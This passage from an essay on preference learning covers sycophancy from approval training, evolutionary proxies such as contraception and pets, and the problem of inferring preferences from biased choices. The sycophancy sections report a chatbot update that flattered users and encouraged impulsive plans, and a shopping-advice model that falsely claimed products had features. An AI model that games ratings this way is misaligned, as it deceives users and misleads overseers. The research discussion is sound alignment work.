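### A learner that makes its own cue

Companion companies make their chatbots warm on purpose, but a general-purpose assistant can become flattering without anyone intending it, because of how developers train it. After a model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers, developers usually train it further on approval. People compare or rate its answers, or a second model predicts what those people would prefer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating is a proxy for how much an answer helps. If people rate an answer slightly higher when it agrees with them, training can make the model agree more often whether or not that helps them, which researchers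 call sycophancy.

When a model is trained on approval, the process that learns people's preferences also produces the attractive cue. In the earlier cases, the cue existed before anyone tried to infer preferences from people's response to it. During training, the model generates many answers, and features that earn high ratings become more common in later answers. The model can become flattering this way even if no one thought of flattery, whereas a baker has to think of adding sugar. If users then approve of the flattery, their approval becomes further evidence that they want it.

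On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave to answers. It thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful separately, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

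Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial users' approval was unlikely to expose the problem, because the model had learned to win that kind of approval.

Kirk and colleagues' figures show how much the timing of a rating can matter. Suppose that making a model warmer also makes its answers less careful, and that users would lower their ratings by 6 points for this (an invented figure). A developer who saw only first-session ratings would find a net gain of 11 − 6 = 5 points and make the model warmer. A developer who saw only twentieth-session ratings would find a net change of 4 − 6 = −2 points and leave the model as it is.

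However, approval may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human judgments. In the collection with the largest gap, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where users were right. It also seems to depend partly on who is asked and how. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured agreeable answers by 23 percentage points, but raters recruited from five countries for a study of diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable ones.

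Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. By the end of the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence that models can become sycophantic mainly by imitation. It doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because these models learned from fixed sets of preference data rather than the reactions of a product's own users. Approval could also influence the imitation stage, since OpenAI, for one, takes some of its example answers from existing models, which may already have learned to please people.

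### Asking again later

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Several papers from 2026 recommend something similar, though *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that researchers still need to build the datasets. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues for balancing immediate preferences against later ones rather than replacing them with a fixed idea of what is good for people.

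Delaying ratings helps most when users eventually find out whether an answer was any good. In *RLHS* (2025), a model that advised shoppers and learned from their immediate ratings began to claim that products had features they lacked, such as 8K resolution. Satisfaction rose while the advice became less useful. When raters first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, the model learned to be more truthful. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed ratings with real users. A browser extension asked people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then asked again after a related event such as a travel booking. When people changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer, they usually lowered it, but only eight people took part.

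Friendship has no equivalent of a delivered product, so a developer has to choose what to measure later. One obvious choice is whether users come back. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to do this with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the researchers' company, Slingshot AI. In simulated conversations, selecting replies using a mixture of 26 signs of how users would react, such as gaining an insight, raised the predicted chance that users would return. Selecting replies only for whether users would agree with them achieved 95% of that improvement, but it also led the simulated users to write shorter messages, which the researchers took to mean that they were confiding less. Returning is therefore another proxy that a chatbot can raise by pleasing people. According to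 the company, a model trained on the mixture improved both retention and signs of therapeutic progress in a test with real users.

Later ratings also come from people the chatbot may have changed. After a month in Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth raised people's ratings of how engaging the model was by 4 points and their desire for future AI companionship by about 6, but it did not improve their emotional health. A developer who used either of the first two measures would therefore favour warmth.

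## Contraception, pets and music, the proxies people keep

A user of a warm chatbot may half believe that somebody cares. People who use contraception know that they are separating the cue, sexual pleasure, from the good that used to follow it, offspring, and they go to some trouble and expense to do so. If they are mistaken about what they want, it isn't because they lack information.

### Sex without descendants

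Natural selection could work through sexual desire because sex usually led to children. Robert Wright says in *The Moral Animal* (quoted in Econlib, 2010) that people are designed to love sex and then to love the children it produces, without necessarily expecting to, and that this design faltered only with contraceptive technology. Another Econlib post objects that non-reproductive sex has been possible since people learned where babies come from. History partly supports this objection, because births in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before anyone sold a reliable contraceptive. Modern methods therefore seem to have made it easier for people to act on an existing wish to limit births.

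Fertility has since fallen almost everywhere. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. Rayo and Robson see the fall in fertility as incomes rose as dramatic evidence that people willingly give up expected offspring for other goods. Parents might instead be having fewer children to set each one up better, and so end up with more descendants. Anna Goodman and colleagues tested this in 2012 with records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and of all their descendants. Smaller families had richer and better-educated children and grandchildren, but fewer descendants overall.

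*I disagree humans don't optimize IGF*, a LessWrong comment about inclusive genetic fitness, argues that people's behavior served their fitness much better before industrialization, and that selection is still "retraining" them for modern life. Both claims may be true of how many children people have, but neither implies that people want fitness or ever did.

Even the desire for children may be a poor guide to fitness. Econlib (2007) reports economist Ted Bergstrom's suggestion that women evolved to want fewer children than would be best for their genes because partners and relatives pressed them to have more. Births fell when women gained influence over household decisions and had better contraceptives. If Bergstrom is right, a system that tried to restore the desire's old function would also have to restore that pressure.

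Many couples who use contraception stop when they want a baby. They want both sex and children, but in different amounts and at different times. A learner that treated their desire for sex as a hidden wish for descendants would get both desires wrong.

### Dogs with babies' faces

In 1943 Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, a high forehead, big eyes, round cheeks and a small nose make adults want to look after an infant. Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested this in 2009 by altering photographs of babies to strengthen or weaken these features. Adults rated the more babyish versions as cuter and said they felt more inclined to care for them. Marta Borgi and colleagues found in 2014 that children aged three to six also judged dogs and cats cuter when the animals' faces had been altered to look more babyish.

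Dogs can produce the cue themselves by raising their inner eyebrows, which makes their eyes look bigger. In 2013 Bridget Waller and colleagues filmed 27 shelter dogs and found that those that did this more often found homes sooner. With so few dogs, another trait, such as friendliness, could have been responsible.

The psychologist John Archer asked in 1997 why people love their pets, since feeding another species uses resources that could go to relatives. He argued that pets exploit responses that evolved mainly for children, and he compared them to social parasites such as the cuckoo. The pet's babyish face first attracts people. Owners then get continuing satisfaction from treating the animal as having thoughts and feelings like their own. Some find the relationship more satisfying than their relationships with people, because the pet's affection seems unconditional.

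The comparison with cuckoos may be fair in terms of fitness. But a warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick apparently can't tell that the chick isn't its own, whereas a dog owner knows the dog isn't a child. The face doesn't explain everything either, since people also love greyhounds and tortoises. Owners mostly say they get company from their pets, and a dog really does provide some.

### Cheesecake for the ear

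It isn't even clear what function music evolved to serve. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake". He argued that people like cheesecake because it concentrates the sweetness and fat they evolved to enjoy, and that music similarly pleases several faculties that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech, separating sounds and recognising emotional cries.

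Samuel Mehr and colleagues disputed this in *Origins of Music in Credible Signaling* (2021), arguing that selection favoured music itself in at least two settings. A group that sings and drums in close coordination shows allies and rivals that its members have practised together and are likely to act together. A parent who sings to a baby shows that the baby has their attention, because it is hard to sing to one child while busy with something else. The second idea might explain why babies relax to lullabies in unfamiliar languages, but Pinker's account could explain this too, since a soothing voice could please faculties that evolved for speech. Aniruddh Patel holds that music is an invention, like the control of fire, which people keep because it changes their lives so much.

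The dispute matters for the history of music, but much less for what a listener wants. Someone who plays Bach alone in the car isn't impressing a rival group or reassuring a baby. If Mehr and colleagues are right, the listener has a signal with no sender or receiver. If Pinker is right, music has no function of its own that a learner could supply in its place. It would be absurd to offer the listener clear speech instead, on the grounds that this was what their hearing was for.

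In *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation*, Grinde and Husselman (2022) treat visual art as something like a supernormal stimulus, because artists exaggerate features that were rewarding to notice in nature, such as the warm colours of ripe fruit. They see no evolutionary benefit in most of the time people spend on art, but think art probably makes most people happier over their lives. They also describe Congo, a chimpanzee who painted without reward and protested when anyone tried to take him away before he considered a painting finished.

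### The proxies as the values

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a general conclusion from such cases in two essays from November 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* compares a taste bud to a screwdriver. The screwdriver's designer intended it to turn screws, but a murderer may buy it as a weapon and a child may use it as a chisel, and nothing in its physical makeup determines which use is correct.

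Yudkowsky separates four facts about the taste for chocolate in the same way. Its cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced. Its shape is its present physical form, a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make people want more of what they have just eaten. Its consequence, for someone who eats too much, may be fewer dates and fewer children. Its meaning is up to the eater. Yudkowsky likes chocolate, wishes it did less harm, and would accept either redesigned chocolate or a redesigned metabolism. Saying that chocolate eaters really want nourishment confuses the cause of the taste with its meaning.

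In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky adds that animals had rewards for fatty food and sex long before any of them could plan. When human ancestors began to reason about the future, they reasoned about how to get those rewards, since none of them had a concept of fitness. The single standard of fitness had become what he calls "a thousand shards of desire". He imagines how strange people would be if they cared only about fitness. They would never have sex that couldn't lead to a child, and grandmothers would babysit until they were too ill to be useful and then kill themselves. He is glad that people aren't like that, though he admits that, being human, he would say so.

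*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes drives as substitutes for natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poison that would otherwise have removed it from the population. This explains why animals have the drive, but people who have learned to enjoy bitter coffee are not failing at anything by drinking it.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls human desires, including love and friendship, "proxies of proxies". It says they are no less precious for that, and that nobody has an obligation to maximise fitness. The reasoning is sound, because where a desire came from doesn't determine what it is worth. By the same reasoning, a gambler's attraction to the chime of a disguised loss isn't worth keeping just because it descends from something useful. Yudkowsky's argument removes fitness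 as a standard for calling a choice mistaken, but doesn't supply another.

### Ice cream, sucralose and bear fat

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use food to argue that knowing how a mind was shaped does little to help us predict what it will want. Aliens who had studied human evolution might predict that people would like something fatty, sweet and salty. Bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream does, but people mass-produce ice cream. People also developed calorie-free sweeteners such as sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI trained to serve people might end up preferring its own equivalent of sucralose.

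*And it was surprisingly good* describes a tasting in which bloggers ate rendered bear fat with honey and salt. Of the six who filled in a survey, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one rated them equal. Both foods averaged 8.5 out of 10. The tasters were volunteers, and they compared the bear fat with their memory of ice cream. A reply, evidently by Yudkowsky, pointed out that the snack is not popular in supermarkets, and others answered that bears are very hard to farm. If so, the success of ice cream reflects what people can produce cheaply as well as what they like, so preferences can't be read directly off sales.

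The economist Robin Hanson (2025) objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that, by the book's argument, any descendants changed by selection or training would be just as unpredictable as AI, so people would have as much reason to fear their own distant descendants. He also doubts that past training is no help in predicting later wants. In a comment on Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argues that the tastes for ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception were predictable, because a mind with limited resources has to recognise success by checking a few features, and a new product with those features will set off the same response. Erich Grunewald replies that this argument works less well for chess, comedy and monasticism.

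Quintin Pope makes a different objection in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Ancestral humans had no concept of fitness, so selection couldn't attach a reward to it, whereas AI systems encounter human values directly during training. Ancestral humans also had no ice cream, so selection couldn't act against a taste for it.

Lieder's point seems right for simple tastes, and it limits what the example can show. Knowledge of function helps predict what will attract people. We could have used it to predict that they would like something sweet and fatty, though probably not ice cream in particular. But it gives no reason to think that someone eating ice cream has made a mistake.

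### Does harm decide it?

A natural way to sort proxies is by their effects, counting a proxy as a real preference if it does no harm. Some definitions of superstimuli are similar. The LessWrong entry *Superstimuli* defines them as modern inventions that satisfy desires better than anything in the ancestral environment but damage survival, reproduction or other important goals. Harm in this rule has to mean harm to the person's welfare, because contraception would fail the rule if harm to reproduction were enough.

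Mountaineering is a hard case for this version. About 1% of people who tried to climb Everest in recent decades died there. Climbers know this, train for years and often go back. Part of the attraction may well be a proxy, since the thrill of danger and the pride of mastering it probably once went with useful skills. Even so, climbers really do want to climb. Grinde and Husselman mention artists so absorbed in their work that they neglect themselves, and many of them would presumably choose the work again.

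The harm can also fall on someone else. Breeders have given pugs and French bulldogs flat, babyish faces that often make it hard for the dogs to breathe. In a 2020 study, Rowena Packer and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 owners of flat-faced dogs, and 93% said they would have the same breed again. The dogs' suffering is a strong reason to change how people breed them, but it isn't evidence that the owners don't want them.

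The rule fails in the other direction too. Suppose someone spends ten minutes every evening reading about quarrels between strangers. They sleep well, neglect nothing and are in no worse a mood afterwards, but they wish they didn't do it and are annoyed each time they notice they have started. The habit does no harm, so under the rule it would be a real preference. Counting the annoyance as a harm would make the rule circular, because whether the habit is harmful would then depend on whether the person wanted it, which is what the rule was meant to determine.

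### Do people want the real thing?

Another simple rule is that people want what is real and settle for an imitation only through ignorance or weakness. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument for something like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person as well as have the experience of doing so.

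*The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a summary of Yudkowsky's essays, also says that people have preferences about how the world is, not only about how it seems to them. So the view that human values are proxies doesn't imply that people want only pleasant feelings.

But people who refuse the machine may just be attached to the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine by mistake, and that they could stay or return to their real lives. 46% chose to stay when he told them nothing about those lives, 50% when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 87% when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison.

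If reality mattered to everyone as much as Nozick's argument suggests, more people should have left for Monaco. Attachment to the status quo plausibly explains why they didn't, but it can't explain why some students gave up the only life they knew for one they knew nothing about, or why 13% chose even prison over the machine. Some of those who left may have been curious. Those who stayed weren't necessarily choosing pleasure over reality, because they may have been thinking of the friends and family they would have had to leave, even though none of them was real.

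Later studies support a mixed answer. In Dan Weijers's 2014 study, 84% of students turned down a machine like Nozick's. When he asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent much of his life in one, which removes most of the effect of preferring the familiar, answers were almost evenly split. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people were much more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to be connected to a machine, so part of the original reluctance seems to be a reaction to the tank and electrodes.

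People also differ over which parts of a thing have to be real. Someone who uses contraception may care very much that their partner's affection is genuine and not at all about having a baby. A dog owner might be upset to learn that the dog was a convincing robot, though they never thought it was a child. A person who drinks diet cola doesn't mind that the sugar is missing. The first two want real affection, from a partner or a dog, and neither would feel better if they were given the outcome that led selection to favour their response.

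### What a learner would take away

A learner that always pursued a cue's evolved function instead of the cue itself would take away people's contraceptives, pets and music. People would lose things they value despite already knowing exactly what those things lack, and no fact about evolution would make them grateful for the loss.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* comes closer to a workable version, because it proposes that AI systems look for human values in the preferences that evolution produced rather than in fitness. Liking flowers and the seaside would then count as values whether or not they still help anyone to reproduce. For tastes that have become harmful, such as the love of sugar, the proposal relies on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. An AI system could use evolutionary theory to recognise that a taste for sugar no longer suits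 people's surroundings, but not to decide whether to change the taste, the sugar or neither.

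## What a preference learner can and cannot infer from these choices

A system that ignored evolution and inferred preferences directly from people's choices would keep selling cigarettes to smokers who want to quit. Researchers have tried to avoid this mistake by modelling how people's choices depart from what they want, including in one early attempt that used doughnuts.

### A stop on the way to the café

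In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulated people walking around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. One of them, Alice, takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. If she had wanted the café and stuck to her plan, she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

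Evans and colleagues explain Alice's route by hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay sharply reduces a reward's appeal and further delay matters less and less. In the simplest version, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + *d*, where *d* is the number of steps until they get it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice values the café meal at 5 and a doughnut at 3, and that the café is five steps away and the doughnut shop three. When she sets out, the meal is worth 5/6, or 0.83, and the doughnut 3/4, or 0.75, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth the full 3, but the meal is still two steps away and worth only 5/3, or 1.67, so she buys the doughnut. Economists would call Alice naive because she didn't foresee this change. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

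The learner infers preferences by calculating how likely a person's route would be for many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and tendency to make random errors. In one test it was given three trips, two ending in doughnuts and one in Beth's detour to the café, and it assigned a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the café. A learner with no concept of temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as random error. When 50 people judged the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, a near-even split that is similar to the model's uncertainty.

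Temptation isn't the only explanation for a trip like Alice's. When people saw it without information about her earlier choices, some suggested that she hadn't known the first branch was open, or that she preferred the second branch's doughnuts. The model also rated these explanations above temptation.

### Orders placed a day ahead

A simpler version of the problem shows what kind of evidence would help. Suppose a customer chooses between a doughnut and a café meal, and that the probability of choosing the doughnut is

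P(doughnut) = 1/(1 + exp(−difference in utility)).

The difference is positive if the doughnut appeals more. At zero, the customer chooses each option half the time, and at +1.39 they choose the doughnut 80% of the time.

A learner that sees a customer choose doughnuts 80% of the time at the shop could infer that the customer prefers them by 1.39. But a customer who really prefers the café, with a difference of −1, would behave the same way if the sight and smell of doughnuts added 2.39. Watching more visits to the shop won't distinguish these two customers, because both will keep choosing doughnuts 80% of the time.

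Orders placed a day ahead, with no doughnuts in sight, do distinguish the doughnut lover from the tempted customer. The doughnut lover should still order doughnuts 80% of the time, and the tempted customer only 27%. The tempted customer is therefore about 330 times as likely as the doughnut lover to order doughnuts exactly three times out of ten. Even a learner that initially treated the doughnut lover as a hundred times more probable should, after seeing that result, assign the tempted customer the higher probability. Eight doughnut orders out of ten would favour the doughnut lover by about 460 to 1.

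| Customer | Doughnuts chosen at the shop | Doughnuts ordered a day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut lover: likes them by 1.39 everywhere | 80% | 80% |
| Tempted: prefers the café by 1, but the cue adds a pull of 2.39 | 80% | 27% |
| Changeable: prefers the café by 1 elsewhere, but really prefers doughnuts by 1.39 near the shop | 80% | 27% |

The changeable customer makes no mistake at the shop. Some people want a swim only when they can see the sea, and it would be odd to call that an error. The tempted and changeable customers make identical choices in both places, so no number of orders would tell them apart. Beth's detour wouldn't either, because she plans it while away from the shop, when both customers prefer the café.

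Ordering ahead also removes only part of the cue. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1998 field experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, people who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than people who chose just after lunch. If hunger at the time of ordering added 1 to the appeal of doughnuts, the tempted customer would order them 50% of the time instead of 27%. A learner would then have to decide which time of day's orders reflect what the customer wants.

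### Why more behaviour doesn't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. They assume the learner can already predict what the person would do in every possible situation, so day-ahead orders give it no new information.

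Even so, any reward function fits the behaviour if the learner pairs it with a suitable planner. The person could want nothing and make these choices anyway. They could also be perfectly rational and want exactly what they choose at each moment, which means doughnuts at the shop and café meals on the order form. A person who hates everything they do and always picks the option they like least fits equally well.

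The tempted customer also has a mirror image, a contrary customer who really prefers doughnuts by 1, likes them less by 2.39 when they are in sight, and tends to choose whatever they like less. Away from the shop, this customer prefers doughnuts, so they order them only 27% of the time. At the shop, the difference is 1 − 2.39 = −1.39, so they like doughnuts less than the alternative and choose them 80% of the time.

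Scientists usually deal with such oddities by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. That program has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Describing the person who wants nothing, the one who wants whatever they do or the one who hates it all adds only a few lines to the behaviour program, so these explanations are among the simplest. Describing the contrary customer takes little more than adding two minus signs to the program for the tempted one.

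These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones. Their main argument is that a sensible explanation has to specify every human bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is right, a learner that prefers simplicity will favour the silly explanations. Even if it is wrong, the learner still can't use simplicity to tell the tempted customer from the contrary one.

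People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation. One example, from later work by Armstrong, is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Assumptions like this rule out the contrary customer. It's harder to find an obvious one that decides between the tempted and the changeable customer, because sensible people disagree about such cases.

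Asking the customer helps, but the learner still needs assumptions to interpret the answer, because answering is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### Choosing a theory of mistakes

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and brainpower (resource rationality). This assumption excludes the contrary customer, since nobody saves effort by working out the best option and then avoiding it. It also gives more weight to choices made after longer thought, so an order form that the customer spends a minute on counts for more than a doughnut they grab in two seconds.

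Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea, that apparently irrational behaviour is a sensible use of limited thinking in an ancestral environment. They object that this would be very hard to work out in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. The second objection has less force against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who need only assume that people use their limited thinking sensibly to pursue their own goals, whatever those are. But that assumption doesn't show whether the changeable customer exists, because someone can decide quickly and be right.

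Many AI systems use a cruder theory, in which people choose at random some of the time. A number called *β* multiplies the difference in utility, so a low *β* means that choices are a poor guide to preferences. If the learner sees only the shop, lowering *β* to treat temptation as random error makes its estimate worse. To explain 80% doughnuts with *β* at 0.5 instead of 1, it has to infer a utility difference of 2.77 in favour of doughnuts, twice as much as before.

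It helps more when *β* varies between choices. Suppose a customer picks doughnuts in eight of ten choices at the shop and three of ten day-ahead orders. If the learner sets *β* at 1 for both and assumes a single fixed preference, it estimates that the customer slightly prefers doughnuts, by 0.20. If it sets *β* at 0.2 for the shop and 1 for the orders, it infers that the customer prefers the café by about 0.55. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this approach to human feedback on AI systems, adjusting *β* for each response instead of using one value for everyone or for a whole situation. The learner still needs some reason to set *β* lower for the shop than for the orders, and the choices themselves don't provide one.

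If a learner understands the mistakes people make, it can learn more from their behaviour than it would if they were perfectly rational. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work that found this, and Beth's detour suggests why. If a perfectly rational person walks straight to the café, the learner can infer only that they prefer it. Beth is easily tempted and takes a longer route to avoid the shop, so the learner can also infer that the café meal is worth at least the extra walk to her.

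A wrong theory can lead the learner to misjudge what a customer wants. If a customer really does love doughnuts but the learner assumes that the cue adds 2.39, it subtracts this from 1.39, concludes that the customer prefers the café by 1, and takes doughnuts off the menu. More visits will make it more confident in this mistake. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that work on imperfect human behaviour often treats errors as temporary and expects more data to correct them, and it examines whether a learner can identify a person's bias from behaviour at all. The day-ahead order works because it is an intervention, which changes the circumstances instead of recording more choices in the same ones.

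Some errors are temporary, as when a newcomer to the area tries the doughnut shop several times before finding out that the café is better. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning in this way. They prove that some methods work under certain conditions and that in other settings no such guarantee is possible. In their models, practice brings people's behaviour closer to what they want. With a strong cue, practice can instead move behaviour further from what they want, as with Adams's heavily trained rats, which kept pressing the lever even when they no longer wanted the food. A preference learner that gave most weight to the latest choices would then be relying on the least informative ones.

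### One more doughnut

Many companies see little of what people choose when the cue is out of sight. A video site, for example, mostly records what users do once they have started watching. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the site to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

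Their model gives each person two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive. If it liked the last item, the person takes another before System 2, which plans ahead, can object. System 2 keeps control only when the last item didn't appeal to System 1. After each item there is a probability *q* that System 2 still wants more, and a probability *p* that System 1 takes another regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* moreishness. Let *v* be the average value of an item to System 2 while it is still interested, and let doing something else be worth 1. The average number of items the person takes is then

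*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and their average net value to System 2 is

*S* = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*).

The term for moreishness increases the number of items and reduces their value by the same amount. With a box of small doughnuts worth 1.6 each, the formulas give these results:

| Doughnuts | *p* | *q* | Average number eaten | Net value to the guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
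| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but stay interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 4.8 |

A host who counted doughnuts would think the last two boxes were equally successful. If *p* rose to 0.8, the net value of opening the box would be −1, and a guest who knew this would not open it. The host would see the guest eat more and more doughnuts and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why some of a platform's heaviest users delete their accounts.

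A more moreish recipe can be better for the guest if it also makes the doughnuts tastier. Suppose that *v* rises by 0.8 times *p*. The best recipe for the guest then has *p* at 0.5, and the guest eats six doughnuts for a net value of 4, compared with 3 for plain doughnuts. The recipe that sells the most has *p* at about 0.87, and the guest eats between 11 and 12 of those doughnuts for a net value of zero.

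The host in this model has no profit motive and wants only to please the guest, but harms the guest by inferring their preferences from the number of doughnuts they eat. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat System 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann mean. On this assumption, the changeable customer is simply a tempted one. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that people can judge in advance what a visit will be worth. Someone who underestimated how hard it would be to stop eating the doughnuts could keep opening the box even though it left them worse off.

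### What the doughnut is supposed to be

So far the learner has tried to estimate how much the customer wants a doughnut, which assumes it is clear what a doughnut is to them. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people mostly value things they infer and can't directly observe, such as another person being happy rather than just looking happy. But these things belong to a person's own model of the world, and the world may contain nothing that matches them. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

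Suppose a customer goes to the vegetarian café because they believe its juice flushes "toxins" out of the body. If the learner adopts the customer's model of the world, it will recommend the juice, which doesn't do this. With its own, more accurate model, it will find that there are no toxins to remove, but it will have no basis for recommending anything else. It could guess that the customer wants to be healthy, which is probably right, but the customer's choices don't strictly imply it.

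Wentworth's argument applies most directly to AI companions, whose users may want someone who actually cares about them. A system that showed convincing signs of care would make them believe they had this without giving it to them. The argument matters less for doughnuts, because people can taste sweetness. The problem may not arise for the frog, whose brain may have no representation of food apart from the signal to snap.

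Wentworth and David Lorell propose in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that people also have to find out what they value, using feelings of reward as evidence. In their example, someone tries escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. The person then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers that estimate, but raises it again after learning that they are healthy. Finally, the person realizes that people have an automatic aversion to eating insects, whatever their values, and partly discounts the disgust. Statisticians call this explaining away, where a second possible cause of an observation weakens the evidence for the first.

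The same reasoning can discount pleasure as evidence of what you value. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you value doughnuts, and then you enjoy one. If you would enjoy 90% of the things you value and only 10% of those you don't, you should now be 90% sure that you value doughnuts. But if you know that nearly anything sweet is enjoyable, so that you would enjoy a doughnut 80% of the time even if you didn't value it, your confidence should rise only to 53%.

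This is a good description of how people talk themselves out of some cravings. But the pleasure people take in music, pets and friends presumably has automatic causes too, and few would conclude that it is no evidence of what they value. A follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, suggests a way to separate the two cases, by defining a person's values as whatever consistent set of valuations most compactly describes all their feelings of reward. A drug rush is then like a television screen that suddenly turns half blue, which a viewer takes as a fault in the set rather than a change in the object on screen.

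By that test a love of sweetness looks like a value, since sweet things please most people reliably for decades. In the follow-up, long-lasting physical changes to a person's rewards, such as those from ageing, also count as changes in values. An appetite drug taken for years might then change what someone values, while a short course would only interfere with the evidence of what they value. One commenter objected that some people who take drugs don't think of the rush as interference. They say they like the drug and plan to take it again. Whether someone dismisses a reward as a fault may depend on whether they already approve of wanting it. If so, they can't have learned from the reward whether to approve.

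Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learners should look beyond preferences to the reasons and values behind them. A preference only ranks one option above another, and people work it out from their reasons and from values such as health or beauty. In their account, a person first evaluates the options by several such standards, then weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. Because the preference is derived from these values, it is a proxy for them in this report's terms.

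Suppose the tempted customer rates doughnuts 2 points above the café meal for taste and 3 points below it for health. If both weights are 1, the total is −1, which gives the 27% share of doughnuts in day-ahead orders. If the weight on taste rises to 2.2 at the shop, the total is 4.4 − 3 = 1.4, and the share rises to 80%. The shop then introduces a doughnut that tastes as good but is only 1 point less healthy than the meal. A learner that modeled how the customer rates and weighs taste and health would calculate a total of +1 and predict doughnuts in 73% of day-ahead orders. One that had recorded only a dislike of doughnuts would still predict 27%.

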